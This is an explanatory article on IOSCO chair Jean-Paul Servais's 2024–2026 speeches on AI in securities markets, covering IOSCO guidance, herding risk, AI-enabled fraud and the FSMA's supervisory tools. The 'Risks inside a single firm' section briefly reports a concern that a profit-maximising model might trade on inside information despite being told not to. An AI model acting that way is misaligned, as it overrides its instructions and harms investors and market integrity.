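# Jean-Paul Servais's speeches on artificial intelligence and securities regulation

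## Jean-Paul Servais, IOSCO and its powers over AI

Jean-Paul Servais chairs the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), Belgium's regulator of financial markets and products. Since October 2022 he has also chaired the Board of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators. Since 2024 he has spoken regularly about artificial intelligence in finance, including its benefits and risks for investors and firms, and why regulators should deal with it together.

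IOSCO's members agree on standards, share evidence and review how far each has put the standards into practice. IOSCO cannot ban an AI product, fine a broker or pass a law, so the practical effect of Servais's statements on AI depends on how well this cooperation works.

### Offices and elections

Accounts differ on how long Servais has run the Belgian authority. At a conference in March 2026, David Wright, president of the financial policy forum Eurofi, introduced him as having chaired the FSMA "for over 20 years". The FSMA counts from its creation in 2011 and adds that he chaired its predecessor, the Banking, Finance and Insurance Commission (CBFA). The Belgian government proposed him as president of the CBFA's management committee on 30 March 2007, according to news.belgium.be's *Commission Bancaire, Financière et des Assurances* (2007), and Powerbase's wiki page *Commission Bancaire,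 Financière et des Assurances* dates the appointment to 20 April. The CBFA changed its name to FSMA on 1 April 2011. So when Wright spoke, Servais had led the institution for almost nineteen years, almost fifteen of them under its present name. The total reaches twenty only if it includes his earlier time as a deputy chairman.

Servais had been a vice-chair of IOSCO since 2016 when the Board chose him in Marrakesh to replace Ashley Alder of Hong Kong as chair (IOSCO, 2022). The members re-elected him in Athens in May 2024, and on 13 May 2026 the Board gave him a third term, which Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Elects New Board Leadership* (2026) dates to 2026–2028. His current Belgian mandate ends in March 2027. Board members choose the chair from among themselves under the by-law in IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee*, so he would presumably need to keep his Belgian post to finish his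 IOSCO term. He also sits on the supervisory board of the European Securities and Markets Authority and chairs the OECD's committee on corporate governance.

### What securities regulators do

Securities are tradable investments such as shares, bonds and units in funds. A securities regulator licenses the brokers who sell them and the managers who run the funds, checks that companies tell investors the truth, and investigates insider dealing and price manipulation. AI affects this work because both licensed firms and fraudsters use it. Regulators have also started to use it themselves. The software and data analysis that regulators use in their work, including at the FSMA, is called suptech, short for supervisory technology.

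IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* sets out three objectives. The first is to protect investors, partly by helping regulators cooperate against misconduct. The second is to make markets fair and efficient, so that no group of users has an undue advantage and everyone gets fair access to prices. The third is to reduce systemic risk, the danger that losses at one firm spread through the financial system. AI could undermine investor protection if a robo-adviser steered savers into unsuitable funds, and it could increase systemic risk if many funds sold at once because their models reacted alike.

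The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also works on risks to the whole financial system, coordinating financial authorities and standard setters. IOSCO covers the securities side and reports its findings to the FSB through the Financial Stability Engagement Group, which is made up of senior regulators.

In *The Role of International Regulators*, a speech in London, Servais (2024) said that IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, across 130 jurisdictions. IOSCO's standards are not necessarily law in those markets, and nobody has measured how many of its standards on AI are law anywhere.

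### From a recommendation to a rule

Under a by-law that IOSCO (2015) adopted, its standards are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. They also cannot override a member's own law. IOSCO's 2021 guidance on AI is one of these non-binding texts.

In April 2019 the IOSCO Board gave two committees, one on market intermediaries and one on investment management, a mandate to study AI. The committees surveyed firms and held discussions with them. IOSCO published draft guidance for comment in June 2020 and the final version in September 2021. The Board then had 34 members, including the regulators of the United States, China, Russia, India and Belgium (IOSCO, 2021). IOSCO works by consensus, so a text must be acceptable to all of them, which probably explains much of the guidance's soft wording.

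After IOSCO publishes a recommendation, each national regulator decides how to respond. It can write the recommendation into its rules, issue its own guidance, decide that its existing law is enough, or do nothing. "We do not have any political legitimacy," Servais said at the Eurofi conference in 2026. He said it was up to jurisdictions to use IOSCO's texts if they found them useful. He regards that as a strength, and he argued this at most length in 2026.

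IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks, which followed the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate, became a basis for European Union law. Its 2021 recommendations on firms that rate companies' environmental and social record influenced a 2024 EU regulation. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also put some pressure on countries to follow IOSCO's 38 core principles by using them to assess financial sectors. But those principles cover securities regulation in general, and the AI guidance is a separate document, so this pressure applies to AI only indirectly.

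IOSCO's reviewers examined how 34 jurisdictions had carried out its recommendations on monitoring trading in an age of fast technology. Most had done so, but some regulators lacked the organisation and technical means to monitor their markets effectively. Such a regulator could adopt the AI guidance in full and still be unable to check whether a broker's model complied.

### Sharing evidence across borders

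IOSCO has a stronger tool in its Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU), created in 2002. If the FSMA is investigating a fake investment fund whose promoters hold their money abroad, it can send a request to the foreign regulator, which supplies bank and brokerage records and the names of the accounts' real owners. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* explains that the foreign regulator can't refuse on the grounds of domestic bank secrecy.

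Regulators must sign the agreement to become full members of IOSCO, which first checks that they have the legal powers to carry it out. Applicants that lack these powers can commit to seeking changes in their law. Full membership does not depend on following the AI guidance.

Servais said in London that regulators made 56 requests under the agreement in 2003 and 6,198 in 2023. He called this roughly 110-fold rise "a staggering increase". The count rose again in 2024, to 6,359 exchanges, according to IOSCO's annual report. Part of the growth came from more regulators joining the agreement, which had eight signatories in its first year and 130 at the end of 2024. The figures do not measure convictions or money returned to victims.

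Servais credits the MMoU with helping to expose the LIBOR manipulation. In *Michael D. Gill Memorial Society Lecture*, a speech given in Washington, Servais (2025) added a case in which the US derivatives regulator recovered more than $18 million in digital assets from crypto Ponzi schemes, with the MMoU as a main tool for gathering evidence and tracing assets abroad. Regulators can also use the MMoU when a fraudster uses a deepfake, because the request concerns the fraud and not the software behind it. However, they mostly exchange records of people, accounts and trades, which help to catch someone who has misused AI but are much less useful to a supervisor who wants to know how a foreign supplier's model works.

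### The 2021 guidance on AI

Servais traces IOSCO's work on AI to *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021), which he called "our foundational guidance" in the 2024 annual report. Alder was IOSCO's chair at the time, and Servais was a vice-chair. The guidance covers brokers, investment advisers and other intermediaries, along with fund managers. It deals mainly with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person.

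Most of the firms IOSCO surveyed used AI cautiously. Most robo-advisers still ran on simple fixed rules, and fund managers used machine learning mainly to support human decisions. But few firms saw any need for new procedures, and many had no compliance staff who knew enough about programming to challenge a model. IOSCO responded with six measures, which were addressed to regulators but described what firms should do.

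1. A firm names senior managers who answer for its AI from development through to daily use, and it writes down who is responsible for what. Someone with the right skills signs off the first launch and every substantial update. A fund manager who buys a model from outside remains accountable for what it does.

2. A firm tests the system away from the live market before using it, in calm and in stressed conditions, and checks that it complies with the law. Monitoring continues after launch, because a learning system can change its behaviour as new data come in. Where appropriate, a broker with a trading algorithm also needs a kill switch, with a tested back-up for when someone pulls it.

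3. A firm employs people who can build and supervise the system, and its compliance and risk officers know enough to argue with the people who built it. It also keeps documentation good enough for the model to survive the departure of the data scientist who made it.

4. A firm knows where it depends on outside suppliers and keeps checking their work. The contract sets out what the supplier is responsible for and what the firm can do if the service is poor. IOSCO had already noticed concentration risk, the danger that many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

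5. A firm tells clients, in language they can follow, when AI affects the results they get, and it gives the regulator enough information to supervise it. An adviser whose software picks a client's portfolio has more to disclose than one who uses AI to sort paperwork. IOSCO did not want unlimited openness, since people could exploit a model whose workings they knew in detail.

6. A firm checks that its data are accurate, broad enough and representative of the people concerned, and it looks for bias in the results as well. IOSCO's example is a model that relies on customers' past behaviour and so works badly for young people, who have little history to learn from.

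IOSCO wrote that regulators "should require" firms to act on testing, staff skills and outside suppliers, but only that they "should consider" requiring action on senior responsibility, disclosure and data quality. The wording on skills is inconsistent, with "should require" in the headline and "should consider requiring" in the explanation beneath it. All the measures are subject to proportionality, meaning that the effort should match the risk. A small firm is not exempt on size alone, because its software may still do clients or markets serious harm.

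Even so, the law firm Debevoise predicted in *Three Takeaways from the IOSCO Report* (2021) that securities regulators would use the guidance at least as a key frame of reference, and perhaps as a benchmark, for more specific supervision. Debevoise made this prediction within weeks of the guidance's publication, so it is not evidence of what regulators later did.

The guidance also predates the public boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Much of the guidance applies easily to these systems. A firm can make someone senior responsible for a chatbot, just as it can for a trading algorithm, and can tell clients that it uses either. Generative AI is harder to understand and test, however. A broker that rents a language model from an AI company can test it with thousands of questions, but usually cannot see how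 the supplier trained it, and the supplier may change it later. In the 2024 annual report, Servais said that the 2021 principles "remain highly relevant" but that generative AI called for "a renewed discussion".

### How to read a chair's speech

A speech by an IOSCO chair mixes his own opinions with positions that the members have agreed. Some organisations warn readers about this. The FSB (2026), for example, printed a notice above the chair's foreword to its annual report saying that the views were the chair's and not necessarily those of the FSB or its members. IOSCO put no such notice on the texts of Servais's speeches in Paris and London in 2024 or in Washington in 2025, so readers have to tell the two apart from the wording and by comparing it with IOSCO's documents.

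Servais's wording sometimes shows whether he is giving his own opinion or describing IOSCO's work. In an interview for Eurofi's magazine, Servais (2026) used the phrase "in my view" to introduce the minimum that he thinks all countries should have in common: reliable information for investors, similar treatment of similar risks, and basic safeguards on governance, risk management and conflicts of interest. He went on to describe IOSCO's work programme, saying that the organisation was preparing a toolkit for supervisors of firms that use AI.

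In the Washington lecture, Servais listed "our recent AI governance framework" among IOSCO's achievements. IOSCO's 2021 guidance is about governance, but it was four years old by then. The first report from its newer working group on AI was recent, but according to the annual report, it covered how firms use AI and the resulting risks and challenges. Neither quite fits the phrase, and a listener could easily have thought that IOSCO's members had just agreed on a new set of standards for AI.

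## 2024: Risks to single firms, risks to whole markets and a working group on AI

Servais said almost nothing about AI during his first year and a half as IOSCO's chair. When he took office in October 2022, he set out an agenda of sustainable finance, crypto and financial stability (IOSCO, 2022). The following April, IOSCO put sustainability disclosures and crypto exchanges in the headline of its new work programme (IOSCO, 2023). In May 2023 he told the International Capital Market Association that his priorities were non-bank finance, sustainable finance and crypto (Servais, 2023). *Sustainable, Digital and Non-Bank Finance*, his speech to the Eurofi forum that September, covered only crypto and decentralised finance under the digital heading (Servais, 2023).

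Servais came closest to discussing AI in June 2023, at a conference of the investors' group Better Finance. He said, without naming AI, that regulators needed to master the same technological tools as market actors to track fraudulent online marketing (Servais, 2023).

*Bridging Innovation and Regulation*, a 2024 interview published by Plimpton, describes the order in which IOSCO's Fintech Task Force, the Board-level group that handles new financial technology, took up its work. The task force started with crypto because of the risks that materialised during the slump that began in autumn 2022. It finished its crypto recommendations at the end of 2023 and then took up AI and tokenisation, the representation of assets such as shares as digital tokens.

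On 12 April 2024 IOSCO (2024) announced a plan with several new projects, including a two-year project on AI. In his statement in the press release, Servais praised IOSCO's readiness to adapt its agenda but did not mention AI. Investment Executive's report on the plan led with threats to retail investors, such as financial influencers and trading apps that work like games.

### The Paris speech

Servais gave his first substantial speech on AI on 22 May 2024, at a roundtable that the OECD and the FSB held in Paris. It was a keynote for the session on asset management and securities markets, according to the OECD's agenda (2024). The other speakers in the session came from the London School of Economics, the fund manager Amundi, J.P. Morgan and the London Stock Exchange Group.

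Servais began with the benefits of AI in the text that IOSCO (2024) published. He said firms already used AI to manage portfolios, improve their own research and make investment recommendations, and that this might cut costs, raise efficiency and give customers a better experience. For example, a fund manager whose software summarises company reports can cover more companies with the same staff. Servais gave no figures for these gains.

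The FSB's official summary, *OECD – FSB Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supports his list but makes the gains sound modest. Asset managers reported fewer errors in allocating money and better use of unstructured information. Firms were mostly still experimenting with generative AI internally and often dropped ideas for using AI because it was the wrong tool for the problem. Participants concluded that AI in finance did not seem transformational "at present".

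Servais told the same meeting that "we have truly entered a new era", but in the interview with Plimpton he said that fintech in general had not yet brought a "truly disruptive revolution". The two remarks are compatible if the first is about the technology and the second is about its effect on financial firms, which was still small in spring 2024.

He then divided the risks into "micro" and "macro". The micro risks mostly arise from one firm's models and its dealings with clients, while the macro risks affect the whole financial system. He listed them in two sentences without examples. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), which the new working group produced the following March, explains most of the mechanisms behind them.

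### Risks inside a single firm

Servais's first micro risk was a lack of explainability. Often no one can work out why a large language model gave a particular answer. A broker who doesn't know why the software chose a fund can't properly explain the choice to the client or easily check that the fund suits them. IOSCO gives the example of a model trained to maximise profit that takes too little account of the law or the client's needs. Participants in Paris similarly worried that a profit-seeking model might trade on inside information even after being instructed not to.

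Bias can come from the data or from how people build the model. If a firm trains a model on its past clients, most of them wealthy, and uses it to decide who hears about a new investment, the model may leave out people who are less wealthy. It may also favour one provider's products over cheaper or more suitable ones.

Servais also named the "robustness of outcomes", meaning whether a model stays reliable when conditions change. Historical data contain few financial crises, so a trading model can do well for years and then fail in a crash. A model can also fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Language models can invent facts and answer the same question differently on different days.

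Conflicts of interest existed long before AI. An adviser who earns more from the firm's own funds has a reason to recommend them. Software can build that preference into the advice every client receives, and the bias may go unnoticed if nobody at the firm understands the model.

Fraud fits the micro category less well because the fraudster is often not a regulated firm. Generative AI lets criminals imitate a person's face or voice, translate a script into many languages and tailor it to each victim. They can also use it to spread false news about a company and move its share price, which harms people who never dealt with the fraudster.

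### Risks across a whole market

Herding means that many investors buy or sell together. Servais attributed this risk to shared datasets, "base models" (large general models that firms adapt to their own uses) and data aggregators (companies that collect and package data for others). Even funds that buy AI tools from different vendors could depend on the same base model.

The following example does not come from Servais. Ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same share. On a given day, each fund's model has a 10% chance of producing a signal to sell, and the fund then sells its whole holding. Average sales are $1 billion (10 × 10% × $1 billion), however the models are related. But the chance that all ten funds sell is one in ten billion (10% to the tenth power) if the models are independent, and 10% if the funds share one model.

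| | Ten independent models | Five funds share a model, five are independent | All ten funds share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| No fund sells | 35% | 53% | 90% |
| At least five funds sell | 0.16% | 10% | 10% |
| All ten funds sell | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10% |

With one shared model, nobody sells on 90% of days, compared with 35% with independent models, so a supervisor who looked only at ordinary days might think the market had become safer. On the other 10% of days, $10 billion of shares go on sale at once, and there may not be enough buyers. The price could then fall sharply and set off sell signals at other funds. The middle column shows that this problem can arise even without complete uniformity.

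Real funds are more varied than this. They have different clients and mandates, and two firms can use the same model in different ways. Some market participants told IOSCO that this variety would be enough to prevent herding. IOSCO said that the question was debated and that there was too little data to assess it fully. It also could not clearly establish what range of models financial firms were using, so nobody can tell which column of the table is closest to a real market.

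Two weeks after Servais's speech, the US Treasury (2024) also warned about many firms relying on the same data and models. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) argued that uniform models could amplify herding. These warnings are not evidence that such herding has happened. At a conference in May 2026, one of the questions for the Atlanta Fed's (2026) panel was still whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding.

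Servais said the dominance of a few AI providers was a problem for fair and efficient competition. Money and Banking pointed out that developing and running a leading general-purpose model costs billions of dollars, so few companies can do it. Financial firms therefore have little choice of supplier, and a fault at one supplier can affect many of them at once. Securities regulators do not directly regulate most of these suppliers. Participants in Paris added that the authorities might also come to rely on the same private analytics and so miss signs of instability.

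In early 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its open model matched leading closed ones after training with a fraction of the resources. IOSCO noted this but said that nobody had yet fully assessed the effect. Cheap open models would give firms more suppliers to choose from, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce herding, since ten funds using the same free model would still pose a risk to the whole market.

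Both risks could affect price formation, the process by which trading turns many people's judgements into one price. A share price is informative partly because buyers and sellers make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If most of them use the same model, its mistakes go into the price and few traders are left to bet against them. Servais said only that AI raised questions about price formation, transparency and market disruption.

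The evidence for Servais's macro risks is weaker than for his micro risks. IOSCO found that academics and regulators had studied system-wide risks less, and it wanted more research on how to measure them. The two categories also overlap, because a model that fails in a crash is a micro risk at one firm but becomes a macro risk if fifty firms use it.

### The AI Working Group

Servais announced in Paris that IOSCO's Board had recently agreed to set up an AI Working Group under the Fintech Task Force. Lim Tuang Lee of the Monetary Authority of Singapore chaired the task force, and Valerie Szczepanik of the US Securities and Exchange Commission led the working group. The task force's chair would report on financial stability to the Financial Stability Engagement Group, IOSCO's link to the FSB, according to IOSCO's (2024) workplan.

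The group's main aim was a "shared understanding" of the issues, risks and challenges of new AI technology, though it also meant to help members with their policy responses. Servais promised a public report in early 2025 on how firms used AI, or soon would, and on what regulators should understand before deciding on policy. The aim was cautious but sensible for an organisation that works by consensus and whose members defined AI differently.

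Seventeen other authorities supplied staff, including those of Brazil, India, Japan, Mauritius and the United Kingdom. The list in the 2025 report includes the European Securities and Markets Authority, on whose supervisory board Servais sits, but not his own FSMA or mainland China's regulator.

Servais said that much of the expertise in AI lay outside finance, and he announced that IOSCO would hold a separate roundtable in Zurich the next day. IOSCO held four roundtables in Europe, North America and Asia between May and November 2024, with technology companies, academics and investor advocates as well as financial firms. In May and June it also surveyed the task force's members and some self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies with supervisory duties. Twenty-four of 33 IOSCO members and six of these organisations replied. A later survey, which trade associations passed on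 to their members, drew 184 responses. These methods can show what regulators and firms believed about AI, but not how often it had caused harm.

The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, later praised the decision to create a dedicated group, because regulators needed to keep up with how firms were using AI.

### The autumn speeches

Servais said little about AI in his two main speeches that autumn. At the Eurofi forum on 13 September, he spoke mostly about sustainability reporting, crypto and cooperation between regulators. In one short passage, he said that AI would naturally become "a major point of attention" in IOSCO's next work programme. He had "no doubt" that jurisdictions such as the European Union would look to IOSCO when considering their approach to AI.

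On a separate panel about AI and cloud computing at the same forum, a regulator said that AI was no longer hype but part of daily business, according to Eurofi's *Navigating AI and the cloud* (2024). Servais's prediction has held up well. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reported that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks.

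In London on 8 October, Servais mentioned AI only alongside crypto, tokenisation and sustainable finance. He warned that "under-regulation invites collapse", as the 2008 crisis had shown, and that "over-regulation may stifle innovation". He favoured proportionate, outcome-based regulation, which sets the result firms must achieve and leaves them some freedom in how they achieve it. Few regulators would disagree, and he did not say whether existing rules on AI were too weak or too strict.

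In Paris, participants in the session on banking and insurance had said that current regulation covered AI sufficiently and was not stopping them from benefiting from it. They were more worried about regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to where the rules are weakest. Some also complained about definitions of AI so broad that they included ordinary statistical models and raised compliance costs. So there was little sign in 2024 that regulation was stifling AI in finance, though much of this testimony came from large, established firms that already had compliance departments.

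Martin Moloney, then IOSCO's secretary-general, sounded more urgent. He warned that regulators risked "falling behind the curve", according to the Risk.net article *Iosco gears up for 'intensive work' on AI regulation*. The article must date from before January 2025, when IOSCO appointed Rodrigo Buenaventura secretary-general, but Moloney could have spoken before or after the Paris speech.

IOSCO's timetable partly supported the warning. Its 2024 workplan set a target of the end of 2025 for any new guidance, to be issued only if the first report showed a need for it. IOSCO published the resulting AI supervisory toolkit in May 2026, two years after Servais spoke in Paris.

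## 2025: Generative AI, investor fraud and supervisors' own use of AI

On 12 March 2025 IOSCO published the first report from its AI Working Group. The report explains most of the risks Servais had listed in Paris. In a statement released with it, he said the report showed the importance of understanding AI's "transformative role" in capital markets (IOSCO, 2025). He added that regulators should keep working together so that innovation did not harm investors, financial stability or market integrity, meaning fair prices without manipulation or deception. The report was a consultation paper that made no policy recommendations and endorsed no country's approach to regulating AI.

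### What firms used AI for

IOSCO asked both regulators and firms which uses of AI they saw now or expected soon, and got very different answers.

| Use of AI, current or expected soon | Regulators and self-regulatory bodies that observed it (30 replies) | Firms and other organisations that reported it (184 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | 63% | 8% |
| Robo-advising | 60% | 7% |
| Internal productivity | 50% | 30% |
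| Sentiment analysis | 43% | 16% |
| Market analysis | 40% | 28% |

A regulator could tick a box after seeing a single broker use AI in that way, so the middle column shows how many countries had some use but is weak evidence of how common it was. The right-hand column is closer to ordinary practice, but the sample was lopsided. More than half of the respondents were in Central or South America and another 15% in Africa, and only 23% had more than 1,000 employees. About half of respondents had adopted AI, counting pilots, and only eight said they had invested more than $10 million in it. IOSCO also found no evidence that anyone was using complex AI systems at scale in trading.

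The same organisations rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each of eighteen risks was material to using AI. Cybersecurity scored highest at 4.26, followed by data privacy at 4.11. Deepfakes scored 3.83 and herding 3.28, the second-lowest score. The low score for herding is weak evidence against Servais's worry about it, because herding mostly harms the market as a whole and a small broker has little reason to rank it highly. About 70 of the 184 organisations gave no score. On several questions about risk, around half of the regulators didn't answer either, which IOSCO thought might reflect gaps in their knowledge.

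### Replies from the industry

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and securities firms, addressed its reply to Servais and to Lim, the chair of the Fintech Task Force. GFMA (2025) wanted authorities to apply and adapt existing standards rather than create new ones for AI. It argued, for instance, that dependence on outside suppliers was a real risk but not a new one, and that IOSCO, the FSB and the banking supervisors already had standards on it or were preparing them. GFMA also proposed a joint IOSCO-FSB advisory group on AI, with industry taking part, to share information and help with guidance.

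The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), whose members work in the bond markets, replied on the same day, 11 April. ICMA (2025) suggested that IOSCO consider a set of minimum general principles for AI, and pointed to recent guidance in the European Union and Hong Kong as a source of common themes. The association also wanted clearer terminology and more work on large models' energy use.

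Both associations wanted regulators in different countries to set similar requirements. GFMA feared that another layer of AI standards would add to the confusion, while ICMA thought a short common list might reduce it. Both represented firms that would have to comply with the requirements, and an investor group might have asked for stricter ones.

IOSCO eventually responded with its AI supervisory toolkit of May 2026, whose tools are non-binding and non-prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). This is closer to GFMA's position than to ICMA's. But the letters may have had little influence, since IOSCO had already written in March that a single approach for everyone would be difficult and that good practices and guidance were one possible way forward.

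### Why generative AI changed the problem

In a speech in Doha on 15 May, Servais called generative AI a significant leap in "complexity, scale, and risk" (IOSCO, *Keynote speech delivered by Jean-Paul Servais, Chair of IOSCO Board*, 2025). He said the tools could produce synthetic financial advice, generate content automatically and simulate a conversation with a client, all in real time.

He did not explain each of the three words, but a comparison with older software helps clarify them. A traditional robo-adviser might ask ten fixed questions and then choose one of five portfolios, so a supervisor can test every combination of answers. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can list all its answers in advance. It can also talk to thousands of clients at once, and they may well follow its suggestions. IOSCO cites an experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) in which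 retail investors followed investment suggestions from an AI tool about as readily as those from a person.

IOSCO found that most firms in 2025 were prioritizing internal, lower-risk uses of generative AI over uses that involved customers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, had become more widely used than older techniques. But four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were still in the back office.

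In Dubrovnik and then in Paris that September, Servais said that 90% of European financial firms had integrated AI "to some extent" and that 72% planned to invest more in generative AI. He attributed both figures to "a recent study", which was by the consultancy EY, according to his footnotes. The 90% could include a bank that does little more than summarise documents with AI. IOSCO's own survey had found adoption of about 50%, though mostly among smaller organisations outside Europe, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

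In both Doha and Paris, Servais picked out four concerns from IOSCO's work: opaque models, hallucination, concentration and gaps in governance. His list did not include cybersecurity, the risk that most worried IOSCO's respondents, although he discussed it separately in Paris.

A regulator can approve an AI system even if its workings are opaque. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the Nasdaq exchange to use AI to set how long certain orders must wait before they can trade. The model uses more than 140 data points and can change the wait every 30 seconds. The SEC conceded that its full details were "not readily intelligible" for most purposes. But Nasdaq had limited the wait to between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions, and fixed it at 12 milliseconds when the market is very volatile. Nasdaq also tested the model for unfair bias and agreed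 to seek approval for changes that go beyond ordinary retraining. Such limits are possible because the model's output is one number, and they would be much harder to set for a chatbot that gives advice in sentences.

Some brokers reduce hallucination, where a model invents facts, by having the software retrieve relevant passages from the firm's own documents and write its answer from them, with references that an employee can check. The model can still misread a passage, and the passage may be out of date.

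Later evidence supports Servais on concentration. In a global survey by the University of Cambridge and its partners between October 2025 and January 2026, 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry relied on the American company OpenAI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). However, a firm that relies on OpenAI may also use other companies' models, in which case it could carry on if OpenAI's service failed.

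The governance gaps arise partly because any employee can now easily use a chatbot, including those with no training in data protection or securities law. Some firms warned IOSCO that a ban could push staff to use AI on personal devices, where the firm could not monitor it, so they offered a closed environment for experiments instead. Australia's securities regulator had found that firms were generally cautious in using AI, but that governance at some firms lagged behind their use of it.

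### Fraud, education and online platforms

Servais dealt with fraud separately from these four concerns. In his *Keynote speech on international work*, given in Paris on 25 September, he said that retail investors increasingly faced schemes that fraudsters devised with the help of AI and spread through large online platforms and social media (Servais, 2025).

Fraudsters can use AI to carry out scams or use its appeal to attract investors. In a relationship scam, the fraudster befriends someone online, gains their trust and then recommends an investment. AI can write the messages and create the false profile. Other fraudsters attract investors by pretending to have a profitable AI business or trading system. Spain's regulator, for example, has warned the public about an unregistered firm with "Artificial Intelligence Finance" in its name.

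Servais's first answer to AI-driven fraud was education. He called investors' critical judgement "their best shield" and said that people who use AI should understand how its algorithms work. AI and fraud prevention were two of the three main themes of IOSCO's annual awareness campaign in October 2025, according to its *WIW2025 Public Report*. Around Valentine's Day 2026, IOSCO ran another campaign, on relationship scams. Servais said in IOSCO's (2026) announcement that "anyone can fall victim to a scam".

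IOSCO also started a TechSprint, a programme in which teams from different fields build prototypes over a few months. It opened applications on 2 March with the AI Lab of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and set the final demonstrations for 8 October in Madrid (IOSCO, 2026). Teams could work on helping investors spot AI-enabled scams, helping them use AI safely to learn about finance, or both. Describing the project at Eurofi in March, Servais said that AI offered "extraordinary opportunities" for financial inclusion and investors' understanding, but that deepfakes and misinformation could erode confidence and harm consumers.

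The best evidence on whether education works comes from another experiment by Ontario's regulator, the OSC. In an online investing simulation, people put 22% more money into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. The OSC then tested "inoculation", which showed people examples of scams beforehand, and a simulated browser add-on that flagged suspicious offers. Both defences helped, and Wealth Professional's *OSC report uncovers growing threat of AI-driven investment scams* put the possible reduction in fraudulent investment at 31%.

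Suppose that people lose $100 to a conventional scam and therefore $122 to the AI-enhanced version. If the 31% reduction applies to the second figure, the loss falls to about $84. This more than cancels the advantage that AI gave the fraudster, but people still lose most of the money. The browser add-on also isn't really education, because it detects the scam so that the investor doesn't have to. Scams are also harder to resist in real life than in a simulation, since a victim may encounter one months after seeing a warning, and from someone they have come to trust.

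So education alone can't be enough against deepfakes, and some kinds of education will help less as the fakes improve. Advice to look for odd lip movements or bad grammar stops working when there are none, but people can still check whether a seller appears on the regulator's register, however convincing the video is. Servais's wish that people understand algorithms seems less useful here, because someone can know exactly how a language model works and still be unable to tell a cloned voice from a real one.

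"But that cannot be all," Servais said of education in Paris, before turning to the large platforms. IOSCO's members were engaging with them collectively so that they would also use their algorithms in the interest of consumers and investors. A platform's algorithm determines who sees an advert, and it can show a scam to the people most likely to respond. If the platform removes the advert before they see it, they don't have to rely on their own critical judgement to avoid the scam.

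Finance Magnates reported in April 2026 that New Zealand's regulator had found 110 scam adverts on Meta's platforms in 24 hours, and that Australia's had removed more than 1,100 from social media in all of 2025. At New Zealand's rate, the Australian total would be about ten days' worth, though the two countries aren't directly comparable. Fraudsters also use "cloaking", which shows different content to different visitors, so a platform's checker may see a harmless page while the victim sees the scam.

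IOSCO can't order a platform to do anything. For 2026, it planned to keep working with social media companies, search engines and internet providers "to advocate for" restricting and monitoring fraudulent content, according to Investment Executive's *Investor access to risky products a priority for IOSCO* (2026). Platforms earn money from advertising, including fraudulent advertising they haven't yet caught. Persuasion may work with companies that care about their reputation, but compelling the others would take national law.

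### The FSMA's own AI tools

*Supervision in the Age of AI*, a speech Servais gave in Dubrovnik on 2 September 2025, is his fullest account of how regulators can use AI themselves (Servais, 2025). He said he was a "big proponent" of data analysis and suptech. The FSMA has put its specialists into one data science team instead of spreading them across departments. At a session that Eurofi published, he said he had created an AI team of economists, statisticians and mathematicians with doctorates. Its tools help to detect market abuse and to judge whether a financial product's returns justify its costs.

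One tool, which the FSMA was still developing, estimates the risk that a company's annual report contains a misstatement.

1. A language model reads the report and extracts information from both the text and the structured data.
2. The software automatically compares this information with other data sources.
3. From the comparison it calculates a measure of misstatement risk, which supervisors can use in their work.

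If a company reported debts of €40 million and another source showed €55 million, for example, the tool could flag the difference. That wouldn't prove a misstatement, since the figures might have different dates or the language model might have read the wrong line. But the tool lets staff start with the reports that look most doubtful when there are too many to read closely.

The other tool, already in use, automatically collects large amounts of material from websites (web scraping) and uses AI to find fraudulent offers of credit. It had helped the FSMA issue warnings about more than 150 such offers. Servais did not say over what period, how many honest lenders the tool had flagged by mistake, or how many of the frauds the FSMA would have found anyway. The figure therefore shows that the tool produces usable results, but not how much better it is than the old method. The figure also concerns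 loans, and investment scams run through private messages would be much harder to find this way.

Servais named four risks in supervisors' use of AI, and they apply unequally to the two tools. The first was opacity. Of a model that nobody can explain, he asked, "how can we trust it?" With the annual reports, a supervisor can at least look up the conflicting figures, even without knowing how the model found them. Bias, the second risk, is more serious if a tool learns from past cases, since it may keep flagging the kinds of misconduct that the authority already knows how to catch. Privacy, the third, matters less with published annual reports than with transaction records. The fourth is that supervisors may rely on AI too much and push aside their own judgement and experience. A busy supervisor might, for instance, leave a report unopened because it received a low risk score.

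His remedies were to hire and train specialists, set a clear framework under existing or new rules, and cooperate across borders. The FSMA had hosted an IOSCO event on suptech in late 2023 with more than 100 participants, and IOSCO later launched an internal forum where members can learn from each other's tools. Servais concluded that AI was "not a threat to financial supervision" but an opportunity that regulators must manage wisely. This seems right for the two Belgian tools, provided that a person checks the results before the FSMA acts on them. Avoiding AI also has risks, because firms and fraudsters use it whether or not supervisors do.

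### How widely supervisors use AI

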